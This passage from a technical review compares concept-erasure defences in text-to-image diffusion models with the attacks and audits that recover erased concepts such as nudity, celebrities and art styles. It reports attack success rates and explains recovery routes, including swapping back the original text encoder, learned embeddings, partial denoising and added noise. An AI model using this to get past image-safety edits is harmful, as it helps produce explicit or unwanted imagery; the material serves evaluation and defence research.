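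The example exaggerates the effect, because real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and most concepts overlap less. But it suggests that the risk is greatest when people retrain a model on concepts close to the erased one. Those are also the concepts that an edit damages most and that users have most reason to repair.

Some indirect evidence comes from moving AdvUnlearn's text encoder into other models. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried it, with no further training, in version 1.5 and in DreamShaper and Protogen, two customised models from the user community. These are UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates for nudity:

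| | Original encoder | AdvUnlearn's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 96% | 16% |
| DreamShaper | 90% | 61% |
| Protogen | 83% | 43% |

The encoder worked as well in version 1.5 as in the model it came from, but lost much of its effect in the customised models. This shows that protection can weaken when the rest of the generator changes. It does not test whether training reverses an edit, because nobody customised these models after the removal.

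An attacker may be able to undo AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any training, by loading the standard public encoder. The same applies to DES.

### TEA: robustness without simulated attacks

Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), by Farashah and colleagues, also retrains only the text encoder, but without attack prompts. It uses 50 explicit prompts, each paired with five safe prompts that keep the same kind of scene. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell the embeddings of explicit prompts from those of safe ones. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, while a second loss term keeps the safe embeddings close to their original values.

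The reasoning behind this rests on an inequality. Let R_unsafe be the chance that an unsafe prompt leads to a picture of the concept, and R_safe the same chance for a safe prompt. Then

R_unsafe ≤ R_safe + D

where D measures how well any classifier from a given set could tell the two groups of embeddings apart. It is the largest possible gap between the share of unsafe embeddings and the share of safe embeddings that a classifier marks as unsafe. If the best classifier marks 60% of the unsafe embeddings and 50% of the safe ones, D is 0.10. With R_safe at 0.01, unsafe prompts could then produce the concept at most 11% of the time. The rest of the generator can use only what is in the embedding, so if the embeddings match, the pictures must match too.

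The guarantee covers prompts drawn from the same distribution as the unsafe group. An attacker picks prompts from outside that distribution, so the evidence for TEA's resistance to attack comes from experiments rather than the inequality. The experiments also use a small discriminator that processes one token at a time, and fooling it is easier than fooling every classifier the inequality requires.

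Aligning every token in the prompt, not just the words that express nudity, helps explain why the method resists attack prompts. In one experiment, MMA-Diffusion's ready-made prompts succeeded 28.3% of the time when only the nudity words were aligned, compared with 1.2% when every token was. The encoder's attention layers spread information about a word across the rest of the prompt, so editing only that word leaves traces of it elsewhere.

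On Stable Diffusion 1.4, attack prompts from three lists succeeded on average 1.1% of the time against TEA, 1.2% against DES and 1.4% against AdvUnlearn, so the three defences resisted them almost equally well. TEA kept a better CLIP score than AdvUnlearn (30.7 compared with 29.2, and 31.5 for the original model). It also trained in about 5 seconds, whereas Farashah and colleagues put the figure for AdvUnlearn at 15 hours. White-box attacks also succeeded least often against TEA. After the removal of ten celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4% of the time against TEA and 6% against AdvUnlearn, a difference of one picture in 50, while it succeeded 92% of the time against ESD.

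These results strengthen the suspicion that much of AdvUnlearn's resistance comes from editing the encoder. TEA and DES resist text attacks as well as AdvUnlearn does, without its compute-heavy search for attack prompts. The tests of TEA included neither CCE, the attack that revealed AdvUnlearn's weakness, nor any attack that starts from a picture.

TEA also avoided RECE's bias towards removing female nudity. Although its training prompts mostly describe women, TEA reduced male and female nudity to similar levels on I2P. NudeNet found only 8 exposed body parts across all 4,703 pictures.

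### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer generators

*VisualErase* and *M-ErasureBench* both tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are newer rectified-flow models, which predict velocities instead of noise, and they encode the prompt with T5 as well as CLIP. Information about a concept can spread further in T5 because every word can influence the embeddings of all the others, whereas in CLIP a word can influence only the embeddings of words that follow it.

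Farashah and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons. The table gives the average success rate of the same three kinds of attack prompt, as judged by NudeNet:

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 42.8% | 66.2% |
| SAFREE | 55.6% | 25.1% | – |
| DES | 1.2% | 24.9% | 31.8% |
| TEA | 1.1% | 7.5% | 24.5% |

DES's large lead over SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 disappeared on version 3.5. On both models, SAFREE blocked about 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. DES fell from 99% on the older model to 42% on the newer one, and TEA fell from 99% to 82%.

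TEA's result on FLUX comes from the encoders reused from Stable Diffusion 3.5. NudeNet's false alarms account for part of the remaining 24.5%. With LlavaGuard as the judge, the attack success rates against TEA were 0.3% for MMA-Diffusion, 0.8% for P4D and 16.5% for Ring-A-Bell. TEA remains vulnerable to Ring-A-Bell, since that rate is still about a third of the rate for undefended FLUX.

The attack prompts are probably too easy a test of defences on the newer models. They succeeded less than half as often on undefended Stable Diffusion 3.5 as on version 1.4. Prompts optimised for the newer model might succeed more often, but Farashah and colleagues report white-box results only for version 1.4.

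Other work on newer generators often doesn't test against attacks. *GrOCE* (2025), for example, reports that its removal method works on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, but its test across the three models uses 80 ordinary prompts about four cartoon characters. In *M-ErasureBench*, ESD and UCE also did well on ordinary prompts, but the Ring-A-Bell attack at least doubled the rate at which the removed concept appeared with each method.

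## Four kinds of probe on seven erased models

When a model stops drawing churches for the prompt "church", it may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may still be able to but no longer do so in response to that word. An attack success rate alone does not distinguish the two. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tried to tell them apart in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) by giving seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 different kinds of help in drawing the erased concept.

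### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides generation, so the model avoids the concept but could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides generation, but the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely under any prompt. In the published abstract, they describe this as reducing the concept's "unconditional likelihood".

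Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. For a picture x and a prompt c,

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x) is the probability that the model generates the image x with no prompt, and P(c | x) measures how well x fits the prompt c. Avoidance changes P(c | x), and destruction changes P(x).

Suppose that, with no prompt, 1% of a model's pictures show a church, 4% show a barn and 95% show something else. Let the fit with the prompt "church" be 0.9 for churches, 0.05 for barns and 0.0001 for the rest. Multiplying the two factors and rescaling gives the first row of this table:

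| Pictures for the prompt "church" | Church | Barn | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Avoidance: the prompt now fits every picture equally well | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Destruction: churches fall to 0.001% of unprompted pictures | 0.4% | 95% | 5% |

Both edited models would pass a test that uses the prompt "church" and counts churches. But when an equally informative half-finished picture replaces the prompt, the avoidance model draws churches again 81% of the time, while the destruction model stays at 0.4%. In place of churches, the avoidance model draws a random assortment of things and the destruction model draws barns.

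A harmless-looking picture also doesn't show whether a model has lost the concept or only the meaning of the word for it. Lu and colleagues point out that even an unedited model produces a coherent picture, not noise, when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. One would therefore expect a coherent picture of something else in both cases.

### Gradient ascent and task vectors

The seven methods are ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE, STEREO, gradient ascent and task vectors. The last two are more direct attempts to destroy the concept. Both need pictures of the concept, and Lu and colleagues used 500 for each.

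Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally lowers the error L of the noise estimate, but gradient ascent raises it on pictures of the concept:

θ_new = θ + r · ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and r is a small step size. The error has no upper limit, so the process never stops on its own and eventually ruins the model. The team stopped it after 60 steps for most concepts and after 10 for two.

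The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily. It then moves the original weights the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − α · (θ_copy − θ_old)

The team set the strength α to 1.75. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.54 in the copy, its value in the edited model is 0.50 − 1.75 × 0.04 = 0.43.

### What the probes recovered

The team erased thirteen concepts, one at a time: ten objects, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Besides plain prompts, each edited model received these kinds of help:

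- an embedding learned from pictures of the concept, the technique behind CCE
- a prompt found by UnlearnDiffAtk
- a picture that the original model had denoised for 5 or 10 of 50 steps, for the edited model to complete
- a finished picture of the concept with a hole in the middle, for the edited model to fill
- extra random noise at every denoising step

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, as reported in the preprint. It covers only the objects, because the team judged styles by CLIP similarity.

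| | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | STEREO | Task vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Learned embedding | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
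| Filling a hole | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.8 | 61.7 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 60.4 | 52.2 |

On plain prompts, all seven methods look successful and nearly equal, but a learned embedding recovers the concept in 71.2% of UCE's pictures, compared with 0.6% of gradient ascent's. After UCE's edit, the U-Net could still draw most of these objects.

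### Searching over inputs

The two searches' results differ most on RECE. UnlearnDiffAtk recovers the concept in 7.2% of its pictures, close to the figure for gradient ascent, but the learned embedding recovers it in 58.2%. RECE apparently blocks the concept from being recovered with real tokens, but not with embeddings that match no real token.

Lu and colleagues' UnlearnDiffAtk figures are probably too low. They measured success rates of 16.6% and 21.0% for the two versions of ESD. In *TINA+*, a study of a text-free probe, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on ESD for four of the same objects, and it succeeded 32% to 66% of the time. Lu and colleagues limited the attack to 30 prompts per concept because it takes a lot of computing. They also trained ESD for only 200 steps, but that does not explain the gap, because a shorter edit should be easier to undo.

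The figures also say little about nudity, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against RECE about nine times as often in its developers' tests.

### Giving the model part of a picture

In one probe, which requires no search, the original model runs the first few steps of generating a picture and the edited model finishes it using the original prompt. Those first steps fix little more than a rough layout. When the original model finishes the pictures itself, the classifier recognises the object in 78.0% of them.

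After ten steps, RECE completes the erased object 45.4% of the time and STEREO 21.2%. STEREO looked almost perfect after five steps, at 3.2%, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of the weakness. Gradient ascent turns the same unfinished ten-step pictures into the object only 3.2% of the time, so the pictures don't already contain the whole object, and the model that completes them must supply the rest.

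The first denoising steps determine some kinds of concept more than others. Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, measured how strongly a concept affects the cross-attention output at each step in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The effect faded fastest for content such as nudity and violence, more slowly for objects and slowest for styles. A picture handed over after ten steps may therefore already contain more of a church than of Van Gogh's style, and results for objects may not apply to styles or nudity.

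The methods differ much less when the model has to fill a hole in a picture. All seven score between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the original model. The hole covers only about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier sees the whole picture, so it can often recognise a church from the part outside the hole. Scoring the same pictures with the hole left blank would show how much of each score comes from that part.

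CLIP similarity, which the team computed only inside the hole, is more informative. It falls from 29.5 for the original model to 22.7 for STEREO, 23.9 for ESD-u and 24.8 for gradient ascent. UCE still has the highest score of the erased models, at 26.9. On this measure ESD-u moves from fifth place to second. The task-vector model scores 25.9, and after the team erased Van Gogh's style it still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although it had resisted the learned embedding well. The standard deviations are around 3 points, so most differences between neighbouring methods are too small to rely on.

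### Adding noise along the way

The standard sampler in these tests is deterministic, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. If an edit only steers sampling away from the concept, small random changes might bring the concept back. The noise probe tests this by adding a little noise after every step. It uses the ordinary prompt, with no optimisation and no picture to complete.

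The probe recovers 30.7% for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u, but only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. In some cases, it recovered a church from a model after both input searches had failed with the same prompt and seed.

Part of this success comes from repeated tries. The team generated 24 pictures per prompt with different noise settings and used CLIP to pick the one closest to the concept. ESD-u shows the concept in 1.0% of ordinary pictures. If tries were independent, at least one of 24 would show it 1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21% of the time, not far below the measured 27.7%. They are not independent, since some objects reappear after erasure more often than others, but a fair baseline would also give plain sampling 24 tries.

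Random sampling can bring back an erased concept even without extra noise. With DDPM, a common sampler that adds noise at each step by design, the classifier recognised the concept in 13.0% of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. Most of UCE's 21.9% can therefore be reached without a special probe, and a leak rate measured with a deterministic sampler may be far too low for a service that uses a different sampler.

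Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise can recover an erased concept. They assume that traces of the concept remain, and they show only that the chance of recovery is above zero. That chance could still be negligible, so the main evidence is experimental.

The final version of the study, presented at NeurIPS 2025, replaces input search in its set of four probes with a small classifier that steers each denoising step towards the concept. The classifier is trained to recognise the concept in partly denoised latents. This probe revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other probes. But because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, some of what returns may come from the classifier rather than the erased model.

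### What appears in place of the concept

The last probe examines what each model generates in place of the erased concept. Lu and colleagues prompted the models with the concept's name at increasing edit strengths and measured how far the pictures moved from the originals in CLIP's embedding space. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures drifted away steadily and often settled on one alternative (the barns in the example above). With ESD, they changed early and then moved little, and the replacements varied, much like pictures generated without a prompt (the random assortment in the example).

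CLIP similarity on plain prompts supports the same conclusion. Gradient ascent (24.3) and task vectors (23.1) have the two highest scores of the seven models, even though the classifier hardly ever recognises the concept in their pictures. Their replacements seem to stay close to the prompt. STEREO resists most probes, as a destructive method does, but it has the lowest similarity, at 19.6, so it replaces the concept with something more distant.

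The way the edits work could also explain both patterns. ESD trains towards a fixed target, so its pictures should stop changing once it reaches that target. Gradient ascent has no target, and a task vector moves the weights along a straight line for as long as α increases. The steady drift may therefore reflect the training procedure more than the loss of a concept. Lu and colleagues also concede that an avoiding method can produce consistent replacements. UCE should do so whenever the defender picks a specific replacement word.

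### How the ranking moves

Ranking the methods from 1 (concept recovered least often) to 7 shows how much the choice of probe matters:

| | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | STEREO | Task vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Learned embedding | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
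| Extra noise | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The broad order is fairly stable. Gradient ascent comes first or second throughout, and UCE comes last everywhere except under extra noise. The order in the middle depends on the probe. RECE beats ESD-u under UnlearnDiffAtk and extra noise but loses to it with a learned embedding or a half-made picture, so a paper could rank either method higher depending on which test it used. Second and third place under the learned embedding are effectively tied, at 0.1 points apart.

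Lu and colleagues say that the division between avoidance and destruction is not absolute, and that some methods, including STEREO and task vectors, behave differently from probe to probe. Later papers tend to treat the division as firmer. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) cites STEREO as an example of work that pursues destruction. That may be STEREO's aim, but it has not clearly achieved it, since a model erased with STEREO still completes one in five half-made pictures.

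### The price of destruction

The methods that resist the probes best also damage the model most. To measure the damage, the team prompted each edited model for the other twelve concepts. Accuracy was 75.0% for UCE and between 70% and 72% for RECE and both versions of ESD, but 60.4% for task vectors, 52.8% for STEREO and 52.2% for gradient ascent.

General damage to the model's ability to draw can explain only a small part of why gradient ascent looks thorough. Gradient ascent keeps about 70% of UCE's accuracy on unrelated concepts. If general damage were the only cause, the learned embedding would recover the erased concept about 50% of the time (70% of 71.2%), but it does so 0.6% of the time.

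The damage still makes gradient ascent impractical as a defence in this form. The test probably also understates the harm to related concepts, because most of the thirteen concepts have little in common. Chatthee and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to preserve closely related concepts, such as Will Smith after Barack Obama is removed. It is also unclear what a perfect edit should do with such concepts. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch's style, and leave the question open.

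### HiRM: a low score without destruction

A method from 2026 seems to escape this trade-off. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, introduced HiRM, which retrains only the first block of the CLIP text encoder but sets its goal at the last block. The version called HiRM-S minimises

(1/T) · Σ_t ‖h_t − s_t‖²

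where h_t is the encoder's final output for token t of a prompt such as "Van Gogh", s_t is the original output for a broader term such as "painting", and T is the number of tokens. Another version, HiRM-R, aims at random directions instead. The split between the two blocks matters. When the team steered the output of the first block itself, pictures for everyday captions hardly matched them any more, with the CLIP score falling from 0.310 to 0.187.

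Lee and colleagues reused two of the probes and copied the other methods' scores from the earlier study. With HiRM-S, the concept appeared in 9.4% of completed pictures and 7.0% of pictures with extra noise. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1%, higher than the original model's 78.0% in the earlier study, which suggests that the two set-ups differ slightly. They report completion results only after five steps, when STEREO also looked safe.

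HiRM leaves the whole U-Net unchanged, so loading the original encoder brings the concept back, as it does with DES. Although HiRM is designed to avoid the concept rather than destroy it, it does far better on the completion probe than ESD-u (32.5%), which retrains the U-Net. A low score on these two probes therefore doesn't prove that a method has destroyed the concept.

The likely reason is that both probes keep the prompt. HiRM turns "church" into something else, which pulls the picture away from a church at every remaining step. An empty prompt would remove this pull. Weng and colleagues saw a similar effect with UCE, which resisted starting latents much better when the prompt named the removed object.

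HiRM may be more useful when combined with other defences. In FLUX, swapping in HiRM-R's CLIP encoder reduced the success rate of three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 87–88% to 38–44%. A version of ESD adapted to FLUX reduced it to 33–41%. Using both reduced it to 4–13%, with almost no change in how well images matched everyday captions.

### TINA: a probe without text

In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve weight edits without a text prompt. They used each erased model to compute a starting latent that matched a picture of the erased concept, then checked whether the model could regenerate the concept from that latent with an empty prompt. For nudity, TINA succeeded against STEREO 81.0% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the best text-based attack. They conclude that this proves current methods merely obscure concepts.

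*TINA+*, a follow-up by the same team, undercuts that proof. It ran the original probe on an untrained network with random weights, and the probe still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases and Taylor Swift in 88%. The probe had found latents that could reproduce the picture without any learned knowledge.

TINA+ rules out many of these false recoveries by penalising paths on which the latent's values become much smaller than they should be at that stage of denoising. On the random network, its success rate fell to 0% for both concepts. On erased models it stayed high, averaging 91.7% for nudity over eight methods, 66.8% for Van Gogh's style, and between 75.0% and 89.5% for four objects. Against STEREO, it succeeded 97.5% of the time on nudity and 46.0% on Van Gogh.

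These results are much stronger evidence than the first set that edits leave visual knowledge in place, but the random network is a lenient control because it cannot draw anything. The starting latent may already hold much of the picture, so a stricter control would be a network trained on ordinary pictures that never included the concept. The twelve edits also leave out gradient ascent and task vectors, the two methods that most appeared to destroy knowledge in the earlier probes.

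TINA+ can also score low on a trained network, as it did in *VisualErase* after the team retrained only the unprompted prediction. That prediction corresponds to P(x), the factor that destruction is supposed to change. Still, the low score could mean either that the style is gone or that the model now avoids it without a prompt, as other edited models do with one.

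## Two audits that look inside the model

The ranking of the erased models depends on the probe used. Two studies from November 2026 look for a measure that doesn't depend on a chosen prompt attack. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how hard an auditor has to push the generation process before the concept appears. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes internal signals from the original model and tests whether they bring the concept back in the erased one.

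### The smallest push that brings a concept back

The picture a model draws depends partly on random noise. An auditor can add a push to the latent at every denoising step and look for the gentlest series of pushes that produces a chosen subject, such as a church. The less often a model draws churches on its own, the stronger the pushes must be. Zhu calls the smallest total push needed the least-action barrier.

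In theory, the barrier has an exact meaning. Let E stand for all the pictures in which a detector finds the concept, and P(E) for the probability that the model produces one of them without any push. The barrier is then

B(E) = −log P(E)

The link between pushes and probability comes from treating generation as a random path. In a short time dt, the latent x changes by

dx = b·dt + g·u·dt + g·dW

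where b is the model's own denoising step, dW is fresh random noise, g sets the amount of noise and u is the push. The cost of a series of pushes is the average of ½∫‖u‖²dt. This equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the paths with and without pushes, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The cheapest pushes that always end in E cost exactly −log P(E).

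Suppose 1% of a model's pictures show a church. Of the pushes that make every picture show a church, those with the lowest KL divergence keep the proportions of different churches as they were. Every path that leads to a church is then 100 times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, so it equals log 100 ≈ 4.6, which is −log 0.01.

Nobody can compute the exact minimum for Stable Diffusion, so Zhu searches for good pushes and reports

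ΔS = min over u of { ½ Σ_t ‖u_t‖²·Δt + λ · max(0, τ − h(x)) }

The first term is a penalty on the pushes, summed over the denoising steps. The second is a penalty that falls to zero once the detector's score h(x) for the finished picture reaches the threshold τ. Because the search can fool a single detector, the main version of the barrier requires both CLIP and the image-recognition network DINOv2 to detect the concept. The model's weights stay frozen, and the prompt names the concept throughout.

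### Barriers and leak rates

To see whether barriers predict what users would get, Zhu generated 1,500 pictures with each defended version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using direct prompts for the concept. NudeNet counted nudity, and an ImageNet classifier counted objects. The search for pushes had used neither, so the barriers and the leak rates do not share a detector. For nudity, Zhu also used the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, which are less explicit.

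| | Barrier | Leak rate, explicit prompts | Leak rate, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 0 | 88.2% | 19.7% |
| SLD | about 0 | 85.5% | 14.1% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Higher barriers go with lower leak rates, but Zhu bases every conclusion on the barriers' ranks because their absolute values aren't meaningful. Taken literally, ESD's barrier of 75.5 would mean about one nude picture in 10³³, whereas NudeNet flagged one in ten. The search finds one series of pushes that works, but much less pushing might be enough.

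Across 18 combinations of concept and defence, covering nudity and five kinds of object, the rank correlation between barrier and leak rate was −0.76, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reverses the other. Zhu also compared pairs of defences against the same concept, and the defence with the higher barrier leaked less in all 18 comparisons. Eleven of these compared SLD with a weight edit, an easy test because SLD hardly worked here. The other seven compared two weight edits. Seven out of seven is unlikely to be luck, but these comparisons cover only five concepts and three methods.

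Barriers can't be compared across concepts. UCE's barrier for churches is 75.9, almost the same as ESD's for nudity, but 85.9% of UCE's pictures still showed a church. For gas pumps, UCE has a barrier of 286 and a leak rate of 26%. Developers can use the barrier to help choose between two edits for the same concept, but not to establish that either is good enough.

The 85.9% leak rate is surprising, because Lu and colleagues found the erased object in only 4.4% of UCE's pictures on plain prompts. Zhu counts a church whenever "church" is among the classifier's top five guesses, which may explain part of the gap.

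More searching lowers the barriers. When Zhu raised the number of search rounds from 60 to 150, RECE's barrier fell from 240 to 146 for churches and from 249 to 122 for garbage trucks. Zhu writes that the order of the tested cases stayed the same, but these two swapped places. A high barrier may only mean that the search missed an easier route to the concept, but a low one is good evidence of weakness because the search actually found an easy route and produced the concept.

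Simpler measurements do nearly as well. The distance between the original and edited projection matrices correctly ordered 18 of 19 pairs of defences, but it requires the original weights and is always zero for steering. Counting leaks in 1,500 pictures takes a few minutes on one graphics card, about as long as computing a barrier. The barrier would be most useful for leaks too rare to count, since a defence that never leaks in 1,500 pictures could still leak about 0.2% of the time. Zhu has validated estimates of such rare events only on a two-dimensional toy model.

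The main results all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A smaller model distilled from Stable Diffusion gave the same pattern for churches and parachutes. Newer generators such as FLUX will need a different definition of the barrier, because their standard sampling process is deterministic and has no random path to compare with.

### What the barriers say about families

Weight edits produce much higher barriers than steering does. In a wider set of 31 defended models, covering painters' styles and objects, the average barrier with a single detector was 258 for ESD, 146 for UCE and 4 for SLD. SLD's low barrier is expected, since it steers generation without changing the weights.

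However, all the evidence on steering comes from SLD at one strength. SLD's results in the thirteen-method benchmark varied widely with its strength, so a stronger setting might have leaked much less in Zhu's tests too.

Zhu also draws a conclusion from the two sets of nudity prompts. SLD's leak rate is six times as high on explicit prompts as on I2P, and Zhu takes this as a sign that SLD leaves the concept intact, while describing the weight edits as stable. But ESD's rate also rises about fivefold, and the undefended model's more than fourfold, because the explicit prompts ask for nudity outright. The relative reduction in leaks is a fairer comparison:

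| | Explicit prompts | I2P |
|---|---|---|
| SLD | 3% | 28% |
| UCE | 81% | 50% |
| ESD | 89% | 90% |
| RECE | 98% | 93% |

SLD does lose most of its effect when a prompt names the concept. UCE gains effect, as it did against starting latents.

Belonging to the same family says little about how two weight edits compare. RECE applies UCE's equation several times, so any reasonable grouping puts the two together, yet their results for objects are far apart:

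| | UCE, barrier | RECE, barrier | UCE, leak rate | RECE, leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 75.9 | 279.4 | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| Garbage truck | 90.0 | 268.7 | 76.7% | 1.3% |
| Parachute | 156.3 | 283.8 | 21.4% | 1.3% |

SLD, a steering defence, leaked churches in every picture, and UCE's result for this concept was much closer to SLD's than to RECE's. Whether a method uses fine-tuning or closed-form editing doesn't predict its rank either. On nudity, ESD, which uses fine-tuning, ranks between UCE and RECE, which both use closed-form editing.

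The gap between UCE and RECE was much smaller in a different audit. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave erased versions of SDXL a partly denoised latent that already contained information about the concept, then scored how strongly the concept returned (lower is better). For nudity, ESD scored 0.87, UCE 0.84 and RECE 0.70. STEREO and AdvUnlearn, whose training includes simulated attacks, still scored 0.65 and 0.72. Their own defence scored 0.21, but its training uses a signal from the same kind of audit. Deng and colleagues concede that their conclusions rest on one audit and three prompt attacks.

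The two audits use different base models and supply different amounts of the concept. Either difference could explain why their results for RECE disagree. An audit's results still depend on such choices even when it avoids prompt attacks.

Results on video, like Zhu's barriers, suggest that the depth of an edit matters. In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested three erasure strategies on text-to-video models. Every strategy left some ability to produce the concept, and robustness increased with how deeply the strategy intervened in the model. In some videos the concept was absent at first and gradually returned in later frames, which a check of single frames would miss.

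### High barriers and text attacks

Zhu compared the barriers of the 31 models with their resistance to text attacks. The two were correlated, with a magnitude of 0.74, but some models with high barriers still produced the concept under a text attack. RECE seems to be one of these models for nudity. It has the highest barrier of the four defences, but white-box text attacks often succeeded against it in its developers' tests.

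The likely reason is that Zhu's search keeps the prompt that names the concept. After a weight edit, that prompt steers the image toward something else, and the pushes have to counteract it. An attacker who finds a different prompt can avoid this problem. In the earlier two-number example, a barrier measured with the forbidden word (1, 0) would be high, even though the input (0, 1) still produces the concept without any push.

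Zhu interprets a high barrier as a sign that the concept has been removed from the model's noise predictions. But an edit that only makes the model avoid the concept when someone names it could equally produce a high barrier.

The theory can cover several prompts at once. If prompt c has the barrier B(c), a user who picks prompts at random faces a combined barrier of

−log( average of e^(−B(c)) )

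The prompt with the lowest barrier largely determines this average. For two equally common prompts with barriers of 2 and 10, the combined barrier is about 2.7. A determined attacker would look for the prompt with the lowest barrier, so the ideal measure of robustness is the minimum over all possible prompts. Zhu computed barriers for four nudity prompts. Finding the overall minimum would require searching through prompts, as a prompt attack does.

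The audit can also help repair a weak edit. Zhu collected pictures that had leaked or that the search had found, learned embeddings from them, and erased those embeddings with UCE's equation. In 1,500 new pictures, UCE's leak rate for nudity fell from 16.2% to zero, and RECE's for churches fell from 7.1% to 2.1%. Erasing ten random directions instead lowered the nudity rate to 1.4%, so almost any further editing would have removed most of that leak. For churches, random directions raised the rate to 8.8%, which suggests that the audit had found something specific. These tests used direct requests, so they don't show whether the repaired models resist text attacks.

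### How a sparse autoencoder reads a network

Shi and colleagues' method, SAE-Audit, needs a way to find the signals for one concept inside the U-Net. At each position in the picture, a layer of the network produces a list of up to 1,280 numbers, called an activation. Each number usually takes part in representing many concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the activation as a combination of a few entries from a much longer list of features:

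z = TopK(ReLU(W_e·(h − b_d) + b_e))

ĥ = W_d·z + b_d

Here h is the activation, z holds the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the activation rebuilt from those features. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖². In SAE-Audit, K is 32 and the feature list is four times as long as the activation, so an activation of 1,280 numbers becomes a list of 5,120 features, of which at most 32 are active. Because so few can be active, each tends to specialise, for instance in fur or wheels. Each column of W_d gives the direction in which one feature moves the activation.

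Such features are better for finding a concept than for changing it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, used them to remove objects from pictures. Strong changes to the features pushed activations outside the range the model normally produces and spoiled the pictures, while weak changes left the object in place. The team got cleaner results by using the features only to locate the object, then replacing the activations there with others from elsewhere in the same picture.

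### Returning the weakened features

SAE-Audit uses pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a pavement. It keeps cases where the original model draws the concept and the edited model does not. An autoencoder trained only on the original model then identifies 30 features that respond to the concept in the original model but much less in the edited one. During generation, the test adds the original model's typical response on those features to the edited model's activations, without changing the weights or the prompt.

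The test uses the same addition for every picture, rather than tailoring it to each prompt as many attacks do. As a control, Shi and colleagues applied the same values to randomly chosen features. If the concept returns only with the selected features, the disturbance alone can't be the cause.

The team applied the test to six weight edits and thirteen concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They excluded 11 of the 78 combinations, mainly because the edit had not removed the concept well enough for a recovery test to make sense. SPEED, a recent edit of the cross-attention layers, failed in this way on seven of the thirteen concepts, and SDErasure, another recent edit, failed on nudity.

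For nudity, the selected features brought the concept back in about half to three-quarters of the test pictures. The team tried two rules for choosing where in the U-Net to add the features:

| | Test pictures | First rule | Second rule | Random features, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 17 | 47% | 71% | 6% |
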